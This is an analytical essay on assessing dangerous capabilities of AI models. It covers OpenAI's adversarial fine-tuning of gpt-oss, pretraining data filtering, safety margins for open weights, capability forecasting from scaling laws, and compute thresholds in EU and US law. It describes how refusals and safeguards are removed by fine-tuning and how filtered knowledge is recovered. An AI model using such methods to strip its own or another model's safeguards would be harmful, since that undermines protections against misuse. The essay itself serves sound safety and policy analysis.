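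The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. The researchers did not fine-tune those models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. The evidence that its release added little to existing risks is therefore stronger than the evidence about how dangerous it could become.

OpenAI also tested its own product against a threshold that it wrote itself and that contains no number. SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence, but their result was less reassuring, since the model performed level with o3 instead of slightly below it. The gap between o3 and the High threshold was not obviously large either. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by July it was treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

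Open models have since improved. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 152 on the ECI, compared with 147 for o3 and 141 for gpt-oss-120b. The ECI does not measure skill in biology, but the argument that an open model is safe because it falls short of o3 no longer applies to the best open models. A new test would have to start from these models. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of small advances could bring open models to the High or Critical level.

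### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer that cannot stop people from fine-tuning a published model might still limit what they can recover by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving the data from several biology-related sources. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which it had not reduced the biology data. With refusals removed from both models, it found no clear difference in biology.

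A more thorough attempt had better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filter searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. One version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

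The researchers tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but overlap with knowledge relevant to weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the ordinary models did, and they scored at about the level of chance on a version without multiple-choice options. They did as well as the ordinary models on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of these safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia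 articles, which did not affect the filtered models.

This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is not much for a serious attacker. By the formula C = 6ND, the attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the model's training compute. The group's cluster performs that many operations in 16 seconds and could train the whole model again on unfiltered data in about eight hours.

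O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The questions and scientific texts they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might require expertise that few people have. Their expectation is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such data an attacker would need.

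Filtering also does not help when the model is given the information at the time of use. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well on this "open-book" test. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given the passages.

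A browser can supply those passages automatically. In OpenAI's test, browsing was one of the two main reasons fine-tuning made gpt-oss better at biology. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. Their argument is fair for facts that are easy to look up, but less convincing for a novice who cannot tell which of 20 papers matters or how to apply it, since a model could help with those steps.

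The experiment is also small by current standards. The models had not learned to follow instructions or use tools, and the researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology only with questions. Filtering is a reason to expect that an attacker will need more data and effort, but it does not justify subtracting a fixed amount from an estimate of the model's possible capability.

### Setting a margin for later improvements

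Testing a model today gives a lower bound on what it will be able to do later. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and then adding a "safety buffer", much like the alert levels that companies set below their thresholds. An evaluator can decide how large the buffer should be by comparing the enhancements used in the test with those that people might try on the model later.

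| Factor | OpenAI's simulated attacker | The group with 2,000 chips | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Millions of dollars for computing | Computing worth $6.5 million to $13 million over 90 days | Slightly larger, if the group spends most of it on one model |
| Skill | OpenAI's staff and training software | Competent engineers who use published methods | Smaller, unless the group recruits specialists in biology |
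| Time | Methods known by mid-2025 | Any method published while the group has the weights | Larger |
| Tools | A browser and a terminal | Better scaffolding, specialist software and other models to assist | Larger |

For the group, the first two factors roughly balance, so the margin depends mostly on how long the group will have the model and what other people invent in that time.

Suppose that each year, new post-training methods improve a model as much as tripling its training compute would. This rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one well. The gain would be equivalent to about 1.7× the compute over six months and 27× over three years. An evaluator looking three years ahead would have to judge whether an otherwise identical model trained with 27 times as much compute would cross the threshold.

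The true figure could be lower, because there may be a limit to how much capability anyone can get out of one set of weights. The gain could also arrive all at once. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, if applied to training compute, would not have covered the 10× gain that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models.

A simpler way to add a margin is to set a lower bar for raising the alert. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the alert level if it passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who can recognise a success has about a 90% chance of getting at least one in 22 independent attempts. But some tasks take far more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. A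 well-funded attacker could pay for that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them on a live network.

### Published and hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can see how people use it, block suspicious requests, restrict fine-tuning, retest the model when a new method appears, and withdraw it if the results are bad. The margin therefore only has to cover the improvements users could make before the developer notices and responds. If the developer retests every six months, that margin would be the 1.7× from the example.

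A developer that publishes weights gives up all of these controls. Users can remove the refusals, as OpenAI's test confirmed, and repeat a failed attempt as often as they like without anyone seeing. The developer cannot recall the copies if somebody discovers a better method two years later. The margin therefore has to cover everything people might add for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker. In the example, that is 27× after three years.

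A supporter of open models could object that a three-year horizon is too long, because someone will probably publish a better model within months and attackers would then use that one instead, so the old model would soon add nothing to the risk. This is a good argument for a shorter horizon when estimating how much risk one release adds. But if every developer relies on its rivals to make its own model obsolete, each can justify a small margin while open models as a whole approach the threshold. The argument is weakest for a developer about to publish the most capable open model, because attackers have nothing better to switch to.

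The smaller margin is safe for a hosted model only if the developer's security is good enough to keep out the thieves who would want it. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses the same controls it would have given up by publishing them.

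## Predicting what a planned model will be able to do

Forecasters may know how much compute the group with 2,000 chips could use and still not know whether its model could guide a novice through laboratory work. They usually predict abilities from compute in two steps. First they predict the model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Then they use the loss to predict how well the model will do on tasks. They predict the loss much more accurately than they predict any particular ability from it.

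### From compute to pretraining loss

A developer can rarely afford to train a very large model twice, so it trains many small ones and extrapolates from their results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using over 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss equation that Ho and colleagues later extended by adding the date. The equation adds a term for limited model size and a term for limited data to a fixed minimum loss. That minimum is above zero because nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty.

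Their results implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its training compute. To check this, they used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. People now call the equation the Chinchilla scaling law.

The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the equation again:

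L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this version to Chinchilla, to the group's training run and to the leading developer's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the last two it assumes 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
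| The group, 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 227 billion | 4.5 trillion | 0.054 | 0.049 | 1.92 |
| The leader, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.025 | 0.022 | 1.86 |

A model with a loss of 1.92 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.7%, and a model with a loss of 1.86 gives it about 15.5%. The leader uses 81 times as much compute as the group, yet their losses differ by only 0.06. Such a small difference can still matter a great deal, because the loss is an average over trillions of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with difficult problems.

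The group's choice of model size would hardly affect the forecast. If the group instead trained a model with 70 billion parameters on almost 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would be 1.93. The equation's constants affect the forecast more. With the original constants, the equation predicts a loss of 1.85 for the group, which is lower than the corrected equation predicts for the leader.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to a program that stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding in the published paper made the error worse. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to try 4,500 starting points and keep the best result. This does not help if each attempt ends too early.

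Even the corrected equation is unreliable when extrapolated to much more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on the original Chinchilla data, using smaller models to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. The equation is mainly meant to help developers choose a model size, which requires less precision. A developer can get better predictions by fitting a new curve to its own small models, as the leading laboratories do.

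### Why task scores are harder to predict

Even if the group's model does reach a loss of 1.92, a forecaster still has to work out how many questions it will answer correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to how testers score multiple-choice questions.

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a multiple-choice question, most of which are not among the answers offered. The scoring program keeps only the probabilities of the offered answers, rescales them to add up to 100%, and marks the model correct if the right answer has the highest share. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one question with four answers and three models of increasing size.

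| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 1.5%, 1%, 0.5% | 5%, 0.6%, 0.4% | 6%, 1%, 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Score | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer doubles from each model to the next and the loss falls steadily, so a forecaster could easily extend either trend. The score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 because the medium model also assigns much more probability to one wrong answer than the small model does. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

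Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was closely related to training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities over the available answers, this was true of only about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence, did not fix the problem because testers calculate it after the rescaling.

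These figures are for individual questions. An average over hundreds of questions can rise smoothly even if results on many of them are erratic, since the errors partly cancel. This helps in predicting an exam score but helps less in predicting danger, which may depend on whether a model can solve one particular problem in the laboratory.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers measured them. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement can go unnoticed until models get the whole answer right.

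In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied the same question using loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested versions saved during training on twelve sets of tasks. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

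Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the exam questions with measures that give partial credit, including the Brier score, and found the same turning point. This is good evidence against the claim that harsh scoring fully explains the turning point. It does not rule out earlier improvement, because the rescaling behind the Brier score could have hidden a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer. A forecaster with access to that raw probability might have predicted the ability.

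The disagreement matters less than it might seem for assessing a dangerous ability. If the only available test shows no progress until a turning point, it gives forecasters no warning, whether or not the model was improving gradually before then. Tests of complicated tasks are likely to show this pattern, because a model that can do nine of ten necessary steps may still fail the task.

The group's predicted loss of 1.92 is below the turning point of 2.2, but that also does not show that its model will pass. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses from different projects are not directly comparable. A turning point for laboratory troubleshooting could be much lower, and nobody knows where it is. Near the group's scale, an error of 0.02 in the turning point would change the compute required to reach it by more than a factor of three.

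### Predicting scores directly from compute

Researchers at Apple tried leaving out the loss altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments. They found that a simple formula described average accuracy on twelve benchmarks:

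−log(accuracy) = A / Cᵅ

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero.

Suppose a model scores 40% and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side of the formula. The formula then predicts 63% with ten times the compute and 80% with a hundred times. It gives 16% with a tenth of the compute and 3% with a hundredth. The curve is smooth, but a developer who had seen only the 3% might have dismissed it as noise and been surprised by the 40%.

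Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On average, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points, or 4.7% of the actual score. The relative error ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a programming test. On mathematical word problems, the predictions were off by almost 6 percentage points.

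The researchers also compared their formula with a two-step method that predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy. The formula's average relative error was 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step versions often fitted the existing results well but predicted new ones worse, probably because small errors in the predicted loss grew in the conversion to accuracy.

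When the Apple researchers fitted the formula, they left out any result less than 5 points above guessing. They therefore tested whether an ability improves predictably once it is visible, and did not show that anyone can predict when it will first become visible. Du and colleagues also observed predictable improvement after that point, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The formula also depends on the training data. When the researchers trained on ordinary web text instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, the models still improved on general questions but did no better than guessing on code and mathematics. An outsider who does not know the group's training data could get the constants badly wrong. The group's run would also be about 1,000 times larger than the largest run used to fit the formula, and the study did not cover post-training.

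There is one well-known forecast over such a long distance. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems. The smaller models could already solve some of these problems, and OpenAI knew exactly how it had trained them. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

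### Learning from models that already exist

An outsider can make predictions from other developers' models instead of training a series of small ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted a common pattern to about 100 public models. They assumed that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark results and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. They could then use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, which acts over several steps.

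For the group with 2,000 chips, an assessor could look up the capabilities of public models trained with similar methods and with 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range from the hardware calculation. The assessor wouldn't need to train a model or have the group's cooperation. But the group has never trained a model, so its efficiency is unknown, and if it selects its data for a dangerous purpose, its model might not follow the pattern of general-purpose models.

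None of this helps much when every existing model fails the test. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning even then. When they fine-tuned small models on a task, the ability appeared at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model, than with only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, it appeared in still weaker models.

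Researchers fine-tuned many saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and recorded where the ability appeared. They then extended the trend back to almost no fine-tuning data to predict where the ability would appear in models without fine-tuning. They tested the prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same series.

The table gives the furthest ahead that the method worked, measured as the compute of the first model with the ability divided by the compute of the best model used for the forecast.

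| Task | How far ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 4.3× |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9× |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3× |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9× |

These distances are short. To predict an ability of a model trained with 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the group would need, at best, an existing model trained with about 1.4 × 10²⁴. The results cover four tasks in one series of models, and on mathematics one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to difficult programming problems that all of Meta's Llama 2 models failed. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the prediction.

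To use this method to forecast whether a future model will help make a weapon, an evaluator would have to fine-tune a current model to do so. If that works, anyone who can fine-tune the current model may be able to get the same ability from it. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning creates the ability or brings out something already there. Either way, success with an open-weight model would itself be a reason for concern.

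### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

A developer may also miss a danger because it tests a model too few times. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of finding one. A service that handles a billion requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small samples. For each request in the sample, they estimate the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if it is far too low for the response to turn up in an ordinary test. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to much larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous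 chemical synthesis.

This method needs a model to test, so it cannot be used before training begins. A developer could apply it to a saved version during training or to the finished model before release. The forecast also assumes that later requests will resemble those in the sample, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works would break that assumption. The method estimates how often harmful answers will appear, but someone still has to judge whether they would be useful to the person who asked.

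### From benchmark scores to uplift

Capability thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, which benchmarks do not measure. Trials with human subjects do, but they take months, and developers often release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict the results for new models. They define uplift as a ratio:

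U = performance with the model / performance without it

They would then estimate it from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × score 1 + β₂ × score 2 + …

The weights, β₁ and so on, come from a regression on earlier models for which researchers have both benchmark scores and trial results. Suppose the regression found that 10 more points on a biology exam raise U by 0.3. If an old model had an uplift of 1.5 and a new one scores 20 points higher, the forecast would be 2.1. The developer would run a new human trial only as an occasional check or when the forecast exceeded a set level.

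The idea is sensible, but there are hardly any data to fit such a regression. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published studies of harmful tasks. Four do not report the number of participants, only one has public data, and four report no uplift ratio. The other five report nine ratios in total, from 0.94 to 2.5, for tasks as different as planning an attack and reconstructing a virus. A regression on even three or four benchmarks could fit nine data points closely by chance.

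The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. In a later trial of what appears to be the same task, the same model had an uplift of 1.5, which was not statistically significant, and its successor Claude Opus 4 had 2.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two results differed by 0.6, more than half the difference of 1.0 between the two models in the later trial.

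A ratio is also hard to connect to a tolerable level of harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that trials should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. In the earlier invented example, where 5% of novices succeed without help, a fivefold increase would mean that 25% succeed and 2,000 more people die each year. The increase society would accept in that example is a ratio of 1.002. For now, the regression could at most help a developer decide which model to test first.

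### How well people have forecast AI progress

Statistical methods leave many gaps, which assessors often fill with expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, provides some of the best evidence of how reliable that judgement is. In 2022 it asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, for predictions about AI and several other subjects. In 2025 it compared the predictions with what had happened.

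Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. For three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the specialists had given a chance of about 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters about 7% to 20%, that AI systems would do as well as they did.

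The Institute found a similar error in a 2025 survey on biological risk. Most of the experts expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. When the Institute and SecureBio checked, OpenAI's o3 had already done so, which means the experts had also misjudged what existing AI could do. The skill tested is close to the laboratory step in the running example.

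A few forecasting questions about a period of fast progress cannot prove that experts will always predict advances too late. The 2022 forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release, and the outcomes are related because the same general progress produced all of them. An assessor who moved every forecast several years earlier could overcorrect. But the errors were all in the direction that matters for safety, with advances arriving earlier than predicted, so it would be unwise to treat an expert's median date as the earliest date to prepare for.

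Experts may also be better at judging some parts of the problem than others. Few people can follow AI progress on hundreds of benchmarks, but a virologist can say which mistakes ruin an experiment and whether a written answer would help a beginner avoid them. A forecast could use experts for those judgements and test results for what current models can do.

### Setting dates for tests

A developer planning a training run can use these forecasts to decide when to test. If training ran steadily for 90 days, the model would have received a quarter of its final compute after about 22 days and half after 45. Snell and colleagues' forecasts extended to models with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute, so fine-tuning tests at these two points might give some warning of an ability in the finished model. The developer should also test a smaller model before the main run, in case that model already has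 the ability.

The saved versions would probably perform slightly worse than expected for the compute used to train them. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which lowers the loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that unfinished runs do worse than shorter runs that have completed this process. A tester should therefore not be reassured by a narrow failure at day 45.

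The forecast should be a range. For the group, uncertainty about the hardware alone gives a predicted loss between 1.89 and 1.95. The assessor also has to allow for unknown data and methods, and for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that post-training improved reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If any plausible combination of these factors puts the model above the capability threshold, the developer should have the safeguards for that threshold ready by the earliest date the model might reach it.

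A forecast can occasionally support a finding of safety. If evaluators fine-tuned several models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and all of them failed an easy version of the dangerous task, a similar model trained with 10²² FLOP would very probably fail too. That conclusion relies on tests of stronger models, which a developer about to train the most capable model yet does not have. The developer would have to show that an ability nobody has seen will not appear, using methods that have predicted such abilities only two to four times ahead in training compute.

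## Compute thresholds in law

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a planned model will be able to do, but developers know roughly how much compute training will take because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore written compute thresholds into law. Developers can work out before training starts whether they will have extra duties, and regulators have time to ask questions.

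Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several other reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. The rule is hard to evade because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

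### Europe's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 27, 2026) presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. This test is indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The group with 2,000 chips would train a general-purpose model with its 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but would stay below the threshold for systemic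 risk. If it put the model on the European market, it would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

For the upper line, a developer has to add up nearly all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the weights | Tests of the finished model |
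| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Training the "teacher" model used in distillation |
| Operations in any number format, all counted equally | Experiments that only teach the staff something, and training separate reward models |

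If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If the group trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, its chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and under the rule on number formats its model would exceed the compute threshold. Developers may choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

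A developer should estimate training compute before the main pretraining run. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, even if training has not finished. If the first estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total, because later fine-tuning could push the model over the threshold. Providers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and hardware from attack. These duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights.

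According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the classification by arguing, with its notification, that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can support this with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, with forecasts from smaller models. Those forecasts are often poor for individual abilities, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot use safeguards such as filters to contest the classification, because they count only as part of managing the model's risk.

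The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, though those with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, order a recall and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It says it will try technical discussions with the company first.

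### The American rules at 10²⁶

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California and New York set theirs in state laws, and President Biden set one in a federal order in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | October 2023 to January 2025 |
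| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| What counts | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Much the same as in California | Training compute, with no rule on fine-tuning or synthetic data |
| When to report | A public report by the time of release; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | During development, and when planning it |
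| Main duties | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Companies report on the security of the weights and the results of safety tests |
| Who can move the line | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The legislature | The Secretary of Commerce |

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither has a procedure like Europe's for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, and neither law's definition mentions synthetic data. California's law applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but the developer does not have to announce the run. The revoked order required notice of planned training, so American regulators now get less warning of training runs than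 they did in 2024.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may not include every leading model. GPT-5 took roughly a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, so if the speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is right, GPT-5 is at about the threshold. A group with 2,000 chips would need four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as indicating such a change if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

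A developer whose modification exceeds this limit has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the developer takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. The European Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification. Its *General FAQ* presents the limit as a way to let most developers build on existing models without new burdens.

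If the group downloaded Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, its further training would exceed a third of that compute after 28 days. If the group trained for all 90 days, the combined total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The presumption of systemic risk would then apply, because a developer has to count the compute used to train the weights it starts from. If the group instead obtained a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could train it for more than six years without reaching a third of the original compute.

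The one-third criterion is far too high to catch dangerous fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers needed only a small fraction of the original compute to remove gpt-oss's refusals, and reasoning training, despite its benefits, probably added less than 20%. A company that did either to another company's model would stay below the criterion. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still cite the significant change in capabilities, but only if it noticed the change.

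A much lower limit would cover thousands of companies that adapt models for customer service or translation. The original provider's duty to consider what others might add to its model is probably better protection. But nobody has that duty when the original model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, as many capable open-weight models were.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine the safeguards. A regulator could require some safeguards from the start as a precaution, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

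If a harmless large model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. This answers the common complaint that thresholds treat such models as dangerous. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because a model below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all.

Heim and Koessler also argue for counting only pretraining compute. The known relationships between compute and performance describe pretraining, and many companies might fine-tune the same model. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14%. Those were good reasons in 2024, but developers have since begun to rely much more on post-training. Europe and California include fine-tuning in the count, which is more work for developers but seems the safer choice now.

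### Testing the objections

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere develops models and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but its argument deserves an answer. A compute threshold works only if compute is a good guide to capability and capability is a good guide to risk. Cohere argues that both relationships are weak. Doctors can use a birth-weight threshold because good evidence connects low weight to harm, but no such evidence exists for compute.

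Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how limited a role the thresholds play in existing laws. This reply works better against some of Hooker's objections than others.

**Efficient small models.** Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it had only about 1/22 of the parameters.

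Newer models support the objection better. Kimi K2.5 scores about as well as Grok 4 on general benchmarks, but its estimated compute is below the EU's threshold, while Grok 4's is 50 times the threshold. The Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2.5 individually, but it would normally have to see the finished model to know that it should. The threshold then gives no advance warning, which is the one thing it was supposed to do better than testing.

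All of these laws count the compute used to train a model, but a model can also perform better if it uses more compute after training to think for longer or make many attempts. A training threshold cannot account for this extra compute, because users can decide how much to use years after training. The threshold is still useful because a more capable base model usually gains more from the extra compute, but developers have to include generous computing time in their tests. A regulator who wanted to limit this kind of compute would have to monitor data centres or customers instead of training runs.

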